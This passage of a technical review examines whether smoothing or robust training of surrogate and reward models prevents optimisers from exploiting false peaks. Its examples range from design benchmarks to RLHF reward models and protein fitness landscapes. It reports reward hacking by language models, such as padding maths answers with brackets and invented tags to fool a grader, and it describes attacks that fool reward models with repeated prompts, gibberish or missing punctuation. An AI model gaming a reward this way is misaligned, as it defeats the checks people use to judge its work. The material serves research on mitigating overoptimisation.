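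Penalties on sensitivity to the weights could in principle detect a runaway slope. In a linear model, for example, predictions for designs furthest from the origin are most sensitive to a weight change. But BOSS and IGNITE measure sensitivity only at the training designs, where this effect is small.

### From a nearby spike to the edge of the search region

Removing a narrow peak can send the search to a worse design. Suppose the true objective is

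f(x) = x − x²/4

and the search may use any x from 0 to 4. The objective rises from 0 to its maximum of 1 at x = 2 and falls back to 0 at x = 4. The data cover only the designs from 0 to 1, so the best measured score is 0.75. The surrogate fits these scores exactly. Beyond x = 1 it continues with the slope it had there, 0.5, and it also has a false spike of height 2 and width 0.05 at x = 1.2.

With small enough steps, gradient ascent from the best measured design climbs the spike and stops. The surrogate predicts 2.85 there, but the true score is 0.84, still slightly above that of any design in the data.

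Averaging the surrogate over noise with s = 0.4 shrinks the spike to a height of 0.25 and widens it so much that the surrogate rises all the way from x = 1 to x = 4. Gradient ascent no longer stops at 1.2 and continues to the edge of the search region, where the prediction is 2.25 and the true score is 0. Smoothing has lowered the highest prediction from 2.85 to 2.25, but the overestimate at the chosen design has grown from 2.01 to 2.25, and that design is now worse than the best one in the data.

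A slope limit of 1 has the same result. It is just loose enough for the surrogate to fit the data, and it removes nearly all of the spike but still allows the line with slope 0.5. Lowering the limit to 0.5 would not help, because the surrogate could still rise at that rate. It would also have to miss at least one of the scores at x = 0 and x = 1 by 0.125 or more.

With a wider spike or a smaller search region in this example, smoothing would have left the maximum where it was or moved it somewhere better. In practice, though, errors tend to be larger further from the data. In *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark for aircraft wing design, the surrogate's error varies most away from the data, which is also where the optimiser goes.

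### A slower search or a better surrogate

Smoothing can improve a benchmark score by slowing the search, without making the surrogate more accurate. For example, suppose the same surrogate has no spike and each step of gradient ascent moves the design by 0.01 times the slope. After 600 steps, the design has moved from x = 1 to x = 4, where the true score is 0, the worst possible. If every prediction is divided by three, the same 600 steps end at x = 2, where the true score is 1, the best possible. But the new surrogate ranks every pair of designs exactly as the old one did, and after 1,800 steps it would also lead to x = 4.

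This particular effect needs plain gradient ascent, because Adam cancels out a constant reduction in slope, though not one that grows during the search.

An experimenter can separate the two explanations by plotting the true score against the distance from the starting design instead of the number of steps. If smoothing only slows the search, the smoothed and unsmoothed surrogates give the same curve, but the search with the smoothed one covers less of it. If smoothing makes the surrogate better at choosing a direction, the true score is higher at the same distance. A surrogate may also be better because it correctly predicts where the improvement ends. The curves may then coincide, but the search stays near the top when given more steps, so detecting this requires running the search until it stops moving.

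In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made this kind of measurement on language models. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained a smaller one to imitate its judgements. They then used reinforcement learning to train a language model to score highly on the smaller reward model, and measured distance as the KL divergence between the language model's current distribution of answers and its original one.

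Penalizing this distance did not change the curve of true score against distance. Gao and colleagues say the penalty had the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that the result may be sensitive to the settings. Giving the smaller reward model more parameters or more data did raise true scores, so the measurement can detect a better model. The penalty also raised predicted scores at a given distance without measurably raising true ones, so the predicted score alone would have been misleading. The experiment did not test smoothing, but a smoothed surrogate could be tested in the same way.

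Distance is an imperfect measure of how much a search has optimised. Gao and colleagues found that, for a similar amount of optimisation, reinforcement learning covers far more distance than picking the best of many random answers. The comparison should therefore use the same search method on both surrogates. Even then, changing a design parameter that has no effect on the score increases the distance.

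A lower average prediction error would not show which false peaks smoothing had removed. *Online Surrogate Repair* (2026) describes synthetic experiments in which a surrogate became more accurate overall without reducing the loss caused by using it for optimisation.

### Why smoothing may be enough for a short search

The best argument for smoothing is that a search encounters the errors near the data first. Gradient ascent usually starts from the best measured designs, so a narrow false peak nearby may stop it before it reaches the broader errors further out. Smoothing is most effective at removing these narrow peaks, which adversarial examples suggest are common in neural networks.

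In the worked example, suppose the search may move at most 1 from the data. Without smoothing, it still stops at the spike and scores 0.84. With smoothing, it reaches the true maximum at x = 2 and scores 1. Both changes are needed, because smoothing without the distance limit leads to a score of 0. The limit also makes it easier to meet Qian and colleagues' condition that the surrogate be accurate along the search path, because it keeps the path short and close to the data.

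RoMA combines the two only loosely. Its step-size rule, which Yu and colleagues describe as a trust region, limits the predicted gain rather than the distance.

The weakness of the argument is that a designer has to choose the distance without seeing the true objective. In the example, a limit of 1 gives the best possible design and a limit of 3 gives a score of 0, but the designer cannot tell from the data which limit is better. If the best designs are far away, a short search cannot reach them.

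Distance from the starting point is also a crude guide to where a surrogate is reliable, because the data may extend far in one direction and end abruptly in another. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares two penalties on a language model optimised against a reward model. Penalising distance from the original model failed to prevent over-optimisation even at fairly short distances, but penalising departure from the region covered by the reward model's data still worked at longer distances.

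### Penalising distance from the data

Yang and colleagues' SPADE method applies the same idea to design. Its surrogate is a diffusion model that predicts a range of possible scores for each design, with mean μ̂ and standard deviation σ̂. The search maximises μ̂ − σ̂, which favours designs whose predicted scores are high and certain.

Let R be the distance from a design to its tenth-nearest neighbour in the data, and m the average score of its ten nearest neighbours. SPADE's support penalty adds two terms to the training loss:

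max(0, μ̂ − m − 0.02 ln R) + max(0, 0.02 + 0.005 ln R − σ̂)

The first term penalises a predicted mean that exceeds the neighbours' average by more than 0.02 ln R. The second penalises a predicted standard deviation below a minimum that grows with distance.

Yang and colleagues intend the first term to lower predictions far from the data. In the published formula, the permitted mean rises with distance, but so slowly that the term would still rule out a runaway slope. In the worked example, with plenty of data close to x = 1, a design at x = 4 has R ≈ 3 and m ≈ 0.75, so the permitted mean is about 0.77, while the straight line predicts 2.25. The term would also rule out correct predictions of large improvements. At x = 2, the permitted mean is only 0.75, but the true score is 1.

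SPADE's theorem concerns a different rule, which subtracts 0.02 ln R from the predicted mean. This is approximately the same as adding a small reward for designs where the data are dense. On its own, the subtraction would be far too weak, lowering the prediction of 2.25 at x = 4 by only 0.02. To cancel a slope of 0.5, a penalty has to grow by at least 0.5 per unit of distance. Yang and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for the penalty, not as a justification of the whole algorithm.

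A larger gap between the idea and the method is that SPADE computes the penalty only at training designs, so nothing in training directly limits the prediction at x = 4. The first term directly lowers the predictions for measured designs that score better than their neighbours, which is itself a kind of smoothing. Any effect on more distant designs depends on how the network generalises. To limit distant predictions directly, a designer could compute the same penalty at designs that a search reaches during training.

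Even so, the penalty seems to help a little. Removing it lowered the best score on all six of Yang and colleagues' tasks, by 1.9 points on average. The difference exceeded two standard errors only on Ant, where the score fell from 0.978 to 0.952. SPADE still scored 0.932 on Ant without both the support penalty and a separate calibration loss, so most of its advantage over plain gradient ascent comes from the diffusion surrogate and the more cautious search. Yang and colleagues also tuned the penalty's weight separately for each task, and they do not say which score they used to tune it.

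In principle, a penalty on distance from the data complements smoothing. Smoothing removes a spike 0.2 from the data, which is too close for the penalty to affect much. Smoothing leaves a straight line that rises for 3 units, but a penalty that grows fast enough with distance can cancel the rise. Neither corrects a broad overestimate close to the data.

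## What do experiments show about where the search ends up?

Searches against smoothed or robustly trained models usually keep finding good solutions for longer. Few experiments establish whether the model's false peaks are gone or the search just takes longer to reach them.

### Longer searches with BOSS

Dao and colleagues varied the number of gradient steps for plain gradient ascent and for COMs, each with and without the BOSS penalty, mainly on Superconductor and TF Bind 8. Both methods scored higher without the penalty at first, but fell behind the penalized versions as the number of steps grew. Dao and colleagues conclude that BOSS makes the search more stable and helps most in its later stages.

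A slower search would produce the same crossing. In the earlier example without a spike, dividing the surrogate's predictions by three gives these true scores:

| Steps | Original surrogate | Predictions divided by three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 300 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 600 | 0 | 1 |

The original leads until step 300 and trails afterwards, although only the speed differs.

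The early deficit suggests that BOSS slows the search. Both versions start from the same designs, and the penalty barely reduces accuracy on the training data, so removing false peaks should not by itself make the first steps worse. But BOSS probably does more than slow the search, because it also reduced the prediction error on designs better than any in the training data. A surrogate that was merely flatter would tend to underestimate such designs even more.

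Comparing the peaks of the two curves would also help test whether BOSS only slows the search. A search that is only slower passes through the same designs, so it cannot reach a higher peak score than the original search. If the BOSS curve peaks higher, the surrogate must also be leading the search in better directions. The test would need many runs, because the final gains for gradient ascent on these two tasks were below one point.

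### Images from robust classifiers

When a search produces an image, a person can judge the result by looking at it. In 2019, Santurkar and colleagues reported that maximising a class score in an adversarially trained classifier produces recognisable images of the class, while doing the same with a standard classifier produces noise. Here the class score serves as the surrogate, and human judgement serves as the true objective.

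Adversarial training must have caused this difference by changing the direction of the search, making the score depend on features that a person can see. Slowing the search would not be enough, because a standard classifier with smaller gradients would still lead it to noise, only later.

Later work applied the idea to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step and can follow a classifier's gradient as they do so. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) reviews this work. Following an ordinary classifier's gradient makes the images worse, but Kawar, Ganz and Elad found in 2022 that a robust classifier reduces the problem.

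A robust classifier can still be confidently wrong far from the data. Hein and colleagues' theorem applies to ReLU classifiers however they were trained, including adversarially, although an image search may never go far enough from the data for this to matter.

A more basic limit of the comparison with design is that the two searches have different goals. A good picture of a dog resembles the dogs in the training data, so a successful image search moves towards that data. A designer wants a score higher than any in the training data, and may have to move away from it to find one.

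### Flattening the reward for an image generator

Kim and Sim's own experiments are closer to design, because the generator has to earn the highest possible score. They fine-tune text-to-image models against a reward model that predicts which images people prefer. The reward model itself stays unchanged. Fine-tuning maximises the lowest reward within a small distance ρ of each image:

r̃(x) = min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of r(x + δ)

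Like SAM, the method replaces the exact minimum with a single gradient step. It also perturbs the generator's weights in the direction that lowers the reward. If r is linear, taking the minimum subtracts the same amount everywhere, so the gradient stays the same, as it does when averaging over noise.

To detect exploitation, Kim and Sim scored the images with two other preference models that played no part in the fine-tuning. The largest improvement came with a fine-tuning method called AlignProp:

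| Generator | Reward used in fine-tuning | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| ordinary fine-tuning | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| fine-tuning on the flattened reward | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the target reward while PickScore fell, as one would expect from a search that exploits errors. With flattening, all three scores rose. But the target reward rose by 8.5 points instead of 1.4, more than it would have if flattening had only blocked exploits, so flattening seems to have made the optimisation itself work better. With ReFL, a stronger fine-tuning method, the gain in PickScore on the same prompts was only 0.17.

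Kim and Sim also tracked sharpness during one fine-tuning run and found that it correlated negatively with PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate.

Kim and Sim chose a surprisingly small radius, 0.01. If it applies to the whole image, as the formula suggests, it amounts to about 0.00001 for each of the 786,432 numbers in a 512 × 512 colour image, which is hundreds of times less than one brightness step of an ordinary pixel. The weight perturbation may therefore account for much of the benefit, though Kim and Sim report that each part helps on its own. They also asked 17 people to compare images, but they consider that study too small to be conclusive.

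### How long a smoothed reward model resists attack

Reward models for language score written answers, and text they overrate is the equivalent of a false peak. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained such models in several ways and then attacked them. One training method, a form of input smoothing, alters the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each piece of a word. It moves them a small distance in the direction that most increases the loss. Training then minimises the sum of the ordinary loss and the loss at the altered embeddings.

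Each attack starts from an answer that people rejected and edits it, up to 512 times, until the reward model scores it above the answer they preferred. At each step the attacker tries 256 edits and keeps the most promising. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and, in brackets, the average number of edits, counting a failed attack as 512.

| Reward model | Simple letter and word edits | Word swaps guided by the gradient | Word swaps proposed by a language model |
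|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 93% (98) | 95% (94) | 99% (49) |
| smoothed embeddings | 89% (148) | 93% (123) | 98% (66) |
| combined training | 63% (276) | 65% (272) | 97% (83) |

Smoothing the embeddings made the attacks take 30 to 50 per cent more edits but prevented few of them, so the search could still reach most of the overrated answers. The combined training, which adds examples of edited text and of irrelevant sentences inserted into answers, stopped about a third of the attacks of these two kinds. Word swaps proposed by a language model, which read more naturally, still succeeded almost every time.

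Smoothing did not protect against inserted sentences either. An irrelevant sentence raised the score of a good answer in 2.3 per cent of cases with the ordinary reward model and in 2.0 per cent with the smoothed one, and stronger smoothing did not help further. Training on examples of insertions cut the rate to 0.03 per cent. An extra sentence changes little for a reader but changes the embeddings a lot, so smoothness under small embedding changes does not protect against it.

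Tamber and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train an eight-billion-parameter language model, once against the ordinary reward model and once against the combined one. An AI judge preferred the answers from the model trained against the combined reward model in 46.5 per cent of comparisons and those from the other model in 42.5 per cent, with the rest tied. Doubling the penalty on distance from the original language model widened the gap, to 45.8 per cent against 38.9 per cent. The language model also stayed closer to its starting point when trained against the combined reward model.

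The combined reward model probably led to better answers because it gave the search better directions, not because the search moved less far. If the ordinary reward model had led the search too far, a stronger distance penalty should have helped. Instead, doubling the penalty with that model lowered the judge's average score against the original language model from 0.29 to 0.21. The improvement may not be due to smoothing, though, because Tamber and colleagues did not repeat the reinforcement learning with smoothed embeddings alone.

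### Training on the exploits themselves

Another approach is to find specific false peaks and lower them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train a language model to write answers that the target reward model rates highly and a second reward model rates very low. They add about 1,000 of these answers to the training data, each as the loser in a comparison with an ordinary answer, and retrain the reward model from scratch.

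The attack worked on three leading reward models, and each had its own weakness:

- Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt.
- Llama-Nemotron 70B accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text.
- Nemotron 340B rewarded answers without punctuation.

Human judges confirmed 79 to 100 per cent of the attacks. An exploit that worked on one model rarely worked on another, so these false peaks seem to be accidents of each model's training.

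In a simulated setting, where a larger reward model supplied the true scores, the quality of the language model's answers peaked after about 50 steps of reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model. With real preference data, it peaked after about 80 steps. With an adversarially trained reward model, answers stayed better than those of the original language model for two to three times as many steps. The best quality reached in the simulated setting rose only slightly, so the main benefit was more leeway to stop training late. Accuracy on a standard test of reward models barely changed, rising from 83.3 to 84.0 per cent.

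Ordinary optimisation seldom reached the worst exploits. Bukharin and colleagues ran it for three times the best number of steps and counted the answers that the reward model scored above average but whose true score was far below average. On test prompts this happened 1.3 per cent of the time, while an attack built for the purpose produced such answers every time. Most answers from the overlong optimisation were decent, with quirks such as too much formatting. A reward model can evidently contain many severe false peaks that ordinary optimisation does not find.

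A second round of attacks still found weaknesses in the first retrained reward model. After that round, the attack no longer succeeded. But it can only find answers on which the two reward models disagree, so it misses any answer that both overrate. Adding many more than 1,000 examples made the final language model worse, perhaps because the examples were too alike.

Lowering the scores of the adversarial answers is closer to conservative training than to smoothing in the strict sense, because these answers are not slight variations on known ones. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) explicitly uses conservative training to try to produce a reward model that a search can maximise without any other restraint.

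### Steering the search towards flat maxima

It is also possible to leave the surrogate alone and make the search avoid sharp maxima. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, train a language model with weights φ to maximise

J(φ) − γ ‖∇J(φ)‖²

where J is the average predicted reward and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty favours weights around which the reward changes slowly.

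Their most useful experiment has a true objective that anyone can check. Language models answered school mathematics problems, and a second language model graded the answers. The grader had the correct answers but was easy to fool. The table gives the true accuracy after training with this grader and, for comparison, after training with an exact rule in its place.

| Training | Small model, grader | Larger model, grader | Small model, exact rule | Larger model, exact rule |
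|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| no penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| penalty on distance | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| penalty on the gradient | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without a penalty, the larger model almost stopped giving correct answers. Ackermann and colleagues saw models fill their answers with brackets and invented formatting tags that the grader scored highly. With the gradient penalty, the search ended somewhere different. Some of the penalty's benefit is unrelated to exploits, since it also added about 3 to 4 points under the exact rule. Even with the penalty, the small model scored 15 points lower with the grader than with the exact rule, and the larger one 8 points lower.

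In a separate experiment on summarising online posts, Ackermann and colleagues tracked the reward model's error as the search progressed. They took summaries from the language model during training and compared the reward model's preferences with those of a larger reward model, which they treated as the truth. When the gradient became smaller, the error on the current summaries also fell. Most studies measure error on a fixed test set, so this is unusually direct evidence that a reward model can be more accurate in flatter regions.

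Their theory shows that a reward model that is too sharp must contain errors, but not that a flat one is accurate. Suppose the true reward has Lipschitz constant L. If two answers lie within a distance δ and the reward model's scores for them differ by more than Lδ, at least one score must be wrong. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the search could still move towards a flat but incorrect maximum, where the small gradient would make the result look safe, though they did not observe this.

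### Checking only the designs the model selects

If a few new measurements are possible, a designer can test the surrogate on the designs with the highest predictions. Ma and Zhao call their version of this test the champion audit. In each round, the designer draws a pool of random candidates and picks the one with the highest prediction, the champion. The designer then measures the champion and one fresh random candidate, and records whether the fresh one is better by more than a set tolerance.

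Testing a surrogate only on random designs can miss how often a search will select an overrated one. Suppose a surrogate badly overrates 1 per cent of candidates and always ranks those at the top. A pool of 100 then has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one of them, in which case the search selects an overrated candidate. Ma and Zhao found a real case in which two linear surrogates trained by the same recipe overrated 24.7 and 25.2 per cent of random candidates. In pools of 1,000, one surrogate's top-ranked candidate was never overrated, while the other's always was.

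They tested the audit on three tasks for which they had the true score of every candidate. Two tasks were to choose settings for standard learning algorithms, with 1,152 and 576 options, and the third was to choose among 15,625 small neural networks. For each of 432 trained surrogates they calculated the regret, meaning how far the champion of a 100-candidate pool falls short of the best candidate in that pool. These are the rank correlations with regret:

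| Tasks | Champion audit | R² |
|---|---|---|
| settings of learning algorithms | 0.89 to 0.99 | 0.59 to 0.80 |
| neural networks | 0.96 to 0.97 | 0.33 to 0.38 |

These figures come from very large audits. With a more practical 120 rounds, the audit's correlation was between 0.80 and 0.94, still higher than R²'s in every comparison. Ma and Zhao acknowledge that a high correlation is partly to be expected, because the audit imitates the same selection that the regret measures. The low correlations for R² are more surprising.

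None of the 432 surrogates is a neural network trained for smoothness, but they include ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. It is about as smooth as a surrogate can be, with a constant slope and no local peaks. On the neural-network task, ridge regression overrated its champion by more than two percentage points of accuracy in 95 per cent of pools of 100 and in every pool of 1,000. On one of the other tasks, random forests and nearest-neighbour models, whose predictions change in jumps, overrated their champions less often as the pools grew. Unlike ridge regression, these models cannot predict a score above the best one measured. The comparison is not a controlled test of smoothing, but it agrees with the earlier analysis of slopes that continue beyond the data.

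Offline design does not allow new measurements, so the audit is mainly useful to researchers with a benchmark. They would also have to adapt it to gradient ascent, which does not choose from a random pool, by treating the designs where the searches stop as the champions.

### A complete map of the false peaks

The eight-letter DNA task, TF Bind 8, would allow a much fuller test because its lookup table covers every possible sequence. Each sequence has 24 neighbours that differ from it in one letter. A sequence is a local maximum of the surrogate if its prediction is higher than those of all 24 neighbours, and a computer can quickly list every local maximum.

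An experimenter would train two surrogates on the same data from the same starting weights, one with smoothing and one without. For each local maximum, the experimenter would record the sequence, the prediction and the true score. The two lists should then distinguish the possible effects:

- If smoothing removes false peaks, the badly overrated maxima disappear and the accurate ones stay.
- If it moves them, overrated maxima appear at new sequences.
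- If it only slows the search, the same sequences remain maxima with lower predictions.

Besides recording the gap between prediction and truth, the experimenter should run the actual search from the best visible sequences and note where it stops, because a peak that no search would climb does no harm. The gap alone is not enough, since shrinking every prediction can narrow it without removing any peaks. Gradient ascent works on a continuous encoding of the letters, so each end point must first be converted back into a sequence.

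The main comparisons for RoMA, BOSS and IGNITE give the true scores of the chosen designs but not the surrogate's predictions for them, so they are not enough to fill in such a map. BOSS and IGNITE would be easy to test this way because each produces one fixed surrogate. RoMA's weights change during the search, so it has no single set of maxima to list, and an experimenter could compare only the search's end points.

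## What happens when the true objective is itself rugged?

Smoothing flattens narrow peaks in the surrogate, whether they are errors or features of the true objective. A rugged objective changes abruptly between similar designs and has many local maxima, so smoothing can hide the best design. The best-studied rugged objectives are those for proteins and drug molecules.

### Interactions between mutations

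A protein's fitness is its score on some property, such as how brightly it glows or how strongly it binds to a target. If every mutation added or subtracted a fixed amount, the objective would have a single peak, and a search could reach it by improving one site at a time. Ruggedness comes from epistasis, in which the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present.

Brookes, Aghazadeh and Listgarten (2022), in *On the sparsity of fitness functions and implications for learning*, use a standard way of separating these effects. When each site has two options, coded as s = +1 or s = −1, any objective is a sum over all sets U of sites:

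f(s) = Σ β_U × (product of sᵢ over the sites i in U)

A set with one site gives that site's average effect, and a set with k sites gives an interaction among all k. Consider three sites, each 0 or 1. A design scores 0.3 for every 0, except that 111 scores 1. The best design is 111, ahead of 000 at 0.9. With s = +1 for a 0 and s = −1 for a 1, the objective is

f = 0.575 + 0.025 (s₁ + s₂ + s₃) + 0.125 (s₁s₂ + s₁s₃ + s₂s₃) − 0.125 s₁s₂s₃

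Without the three-way interaction (the last term), 000 would be the best design. Even with it, a search that changes one site at a time gets stuck at 000, because the score falls to 0.6 and then 0.3 before it reaches 1.

The NK model, which *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* reviews, generates artificial objectives with adjustable ruggedness. Each of N sites makes a random contribution that depends on its own state and the states of K other sites, and the score is the average contribution. With K = 0, the contributions add up independently and there is one peak. With K = N − 1, every mutation redraws every contribution, so neighbouring designs have unrelated scores. The probability that a design scores higher than all N of its neighbours is then 1/(N + 1), which gives about 585 local maxima among the 8,192 designs with 13 two-option sites.

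No surrogate, smooth or not, can work at that extreme, because the measured scores give no information about the other designs. For smaller K, a mutation redraws on average K + 1 of the N contributions, so similar designs still share much of their score, and smoothing relies on this shared part.

Real proteins seem to be far from this extreme. Brookes and colleagues analysed two proteins for which experimenters had measured all or nearly all combinations of a set of mutations. In a blue fluorescent protein with 13 variable sites, the 25 largest of 8,192 coefficients explained over 95 per cent of the variance in brightness. In a yeast protein with 11 sites, the 25 largest of 2,048 explained over 80 per cent. But Eble, Joswig and Lamberti (2020), in *Higher-Order Interactions in Fitness Landscapes Are Sparse*, found that the rare higher-order interactions in genetic and gut-microbiome data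 still had significant effects on fitness.

### Similar molecules with very different potency

In drug design, the equivalent problem is the activity cliff, a pair of molecules with nearly the same structure but very different potency. Replacing a single atom can change binding strength by a factor of ten to a thousand, according to *How effective are contrastive learning-based approaches for activity-cliff prediction?*

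Cliffs are common in the data that designers use. *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs* (van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni, 2022) defines a cliff as a pair of molecules that are at least 90 per cent similar by one of three measures and differ at least tenfold in potency. Across 30 drug targets, 9 to 54 per cent of the molecules belonged to at least one cliff. These figures come from *Correction to “Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs”* (2023), which van Tilborg and colleagues published after finding a bug in how they had split the data. The bug did not change their conclusions.

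All 24 modelling methods tested struggled with cliffs. On some targets, a model's typical error was up to 0.52 larger on cliff molecules than overall, on a scale where 1 means a tenfold change in potency. Neural networks that learned directly from a molecule's graph or text formula generally did worse than simpler models with hand-designed features. Overall error and cliff error were still closely correlated (0.91 on average), so the model that was more accurate overall was usually also better on cliffs, though less reliably on small datasets.

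Cliffs are among the steepest pairs in the data, so a tight slope limit prevents a surrogate from fitting them. A learned representation may not solve the problem. *MaskMol* (2024) describes how a network can represent the two molecules in a cliff almost identically. *GraphCliff* (2025) measured the rank correlation between representation distances and activity differences on one target with many cliffs. The best representation reached only 0.21, about twice the correlation of the strongest alternative. A surrogate that is smooth in such a space must make similar predictions for molecules that may have very different potencies.

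### Measuring roughness

Aldeghi, Graff and colleagues (2022), in *Roughness of Molecular Property Landscapes and Its Impact on Modellability*, propose a single number for the roughness of a whole dataset. Their index, ROGI, groups molecules that lie within a distance t of one another and replaces each molecule's score by its group's average. As t grows, the groups merge and the spread of the scores shrinks. In a rough dataset, it shrinks early, because close neighbours have very different scores that average out. With scores and distances scaled to run from 0 to 1, the index is

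ROGI = ∫ 2(σ₀ − σₜ) dt, for t from 0 to 1

where σₜ is the standard deviation of the scores after grouping at distance t. Take four molecules in two close pairs, 0.1 apart within each pair and 1 apart between pairs. If one pair scores 0 and 0 and the other 1 and 1, grouping the pairs changes nothing and the index is 0. If each pair scores 0 and 1, all the spread disappears at t = 0.1 and the index is 0.9.

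Aldeghi and colleagues compared ROGI with the prediction error of five kinds of model on 55 datasets. On 12 datasets of drug absorption, toxicity and similar properties, the correlation was 0.88 to 0.99. On the 30 drug targets that van Tilborg and colleagues assembled, it was 0.56 to 0.89 when 16 physical and chemical properties described each molecule. It was only 0.15 to 0.39 with fingerprints, which record the small substructures in a molecule. Aldeghi and colleagues suggest that these datasets were too alike in roughness and error for a strong correlation to appear.

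The index also depends on how the designer describes the molecules. For the same 30 targets, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.11 with fingerprints and from 0.18 to 0.38 with the 16 properties. Measurement noise also distorts it, usually making smooth objectives look rougher and rough ones look smoother. Without further assumptions, a designer therefore cannot tell from the data how much smoothing the true objective will tolerate.

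Roughness also does not measure how hard an objective is to optimise. Flipping the sign of an objective leaves its roughness unchanged, but finding one good molecule among thousands of bad ones is much harder than finding any one of thousands of good ones. Aldeghi and colleagues give this as one reason for testing their index against prediction error rather than search success.

### Smoothing the scores on a graph of proteins

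The methods described so far smooth the surrogate during training or search. Kirjner, Samusevich and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Protein Optimization with Smoothed Fitness Landscapes*, smooth the scores that the surrogate learns from:

1. Train a network on the measured proteins.
2. Create new sequences by random mutation until there are 250,000 in total, and let the network predict the scores of the new ones.
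3. Build a graph that links each sequence to its nearest neighbours, counting distance in mutations.
4. Replace the scores by smoothed scores, which differ less between linked sequences.
5. Train a new network on the smoothed scores and search for its best designs.

For the fourth step, let Y be the list of scores. The smoothed list Ŷ minimises

‖Y − Ŷ‖² + g × (sum of (ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ)² over all links)

where g is the strength of the smoothing. The solution is

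Ŷ = (I + gL)⁻¹ Y

Here I is the identity matrix and L is the graph Laplacian. Multiplying a list of scores by L gives each sequence the sum of the differences between its score and its neighbours' scores. For two linked sequences with scores 0 and 1, smoothing with g = 1 gives 1/3 and 2/3.

Every smoothed score is a weighted average of the original scores, so any prediction above the highest score in the graph comes from how the new network extrapolates. The same is true when training on noisy inputs.

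### How smoothing can move the maximum

When the graph contains every two-option sequence and links those that differ at one site, smoothing multiplies an interaction among k sites by

1 / (1 + 2gk)

A three-way interaction changes sign along every link, so it produces more differences between neighbours than a single-site effect of the same size, and the penalty reduces it more. With g = 1, single-site effects keep 1/3 of their size, pairwise interactions 1/5 and three-way interactions 1/7. In the three-site example, this gives:

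| Design | True score | Smoothed score, g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.9 | 0.657 |
| one 1 and two 0s | 0.6 | 0.576 |
| two 1s and one 0 | 0.3 | 0.524 |
| 111 | 1.0 | 0.643 |

Design 000 has the highest smoothed score, but it is the wrong design. The data contained every true score without noise, so smoothing alone caused the mistake. The single-site effects favour 000 by 0.15, and the three-way interaction favours 111 by 0.25. Smoothing reduces these differences to 0.050 and 0.036, which moves 000 ahead of 111. The two designs tie at g = 0.25, and any stronger smoothing puts 000 first.

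Much of this shrinkage is harmless, since reducing every effect by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged. Even very strong smoothing reduces a k-way interaction by at most a further factor of k compared with a single-site effect. The ranking changes only where the competing effects are fairly close in size, as they are here. The exact factors do not apply to Kirjner and colleagues' graph, which is much less regular because it covers a tiny part of the space of possible proteins and uses 20 amino acids.

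A penalty that favours fewer interactions would treat this example differently. Brookes and colleagues used LASSO, which favours models with few non-zero coefficients. When every design has been measured, LASSO moves each coefficient towards zero by the same amount, however many sites it involves. Moving every coefficient except the average by 0.02 gives 0.98 for 111 and 0.80 for 000, so the right design still ranks first. LASSO can also work with incomplete data. With 575 of the 8,192 measurements of the blue fluorescent protein, its predictions explained about 95 per cent of the variance. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) notes that neural networks can favour low-order structure and that a similar sparsity penalty can help them recover higher-order interactions.

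### Results on two proteins

Kirjner and colleagues tested their method on green fluorescent protein (GFP), scored by brightness, and on AAV, a virus whose outer shell can carry DNA into cells. In the hard tasks, the surrogate was trained only on sequences in the bottom 30 per cent of scores, all at least seven mutations away from any sequence in the top 1 per cent. That left 2,426 GFP sequences and 3,448 AAV sequences for training.

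Their search method, Gibbs With Gradients, uses the surrogate's gradient to estimate the effect of every possible single mutation. It picks one at random, with higher probability for those predicted to help, then accepts or rejects it. Kirjner and colleagues also ran six existing methods on the smoothed surrogate. The table shows the median predicted score of 128 designs, scaled so that 0 is the lowest score in the full data and 1 is the highest.

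| Search method | GFP hard, plain | GFP hard, smoothed | AAV hard, plain | AAV hard, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs With Gradients | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CbAS | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| AdaLead (greedy search) | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GFlowNets (generative model) | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bayesian optimization | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| COMs | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
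| PEX (search near known designs) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The largest gains far exceed those of BOSS and IGNITE, and they apply to the median design rather than only the best of 128. But several methods gained nothing, and their own limits may have mattered more than the surrogate's roughness. PEX, for instance, stayed within about one mutation of the starting sequences.

The baseline for the main result is uncertain. In the paper's appendix, the plain sampler scores 0.10 instead of 0.00 on the hard GFP task, and 0.51 instead of 0.10 on a medium GFP task. Smoothing raises the medium-task score to 0.76, a gain of either 0.25 or 0.66, depending on which baseline is right.

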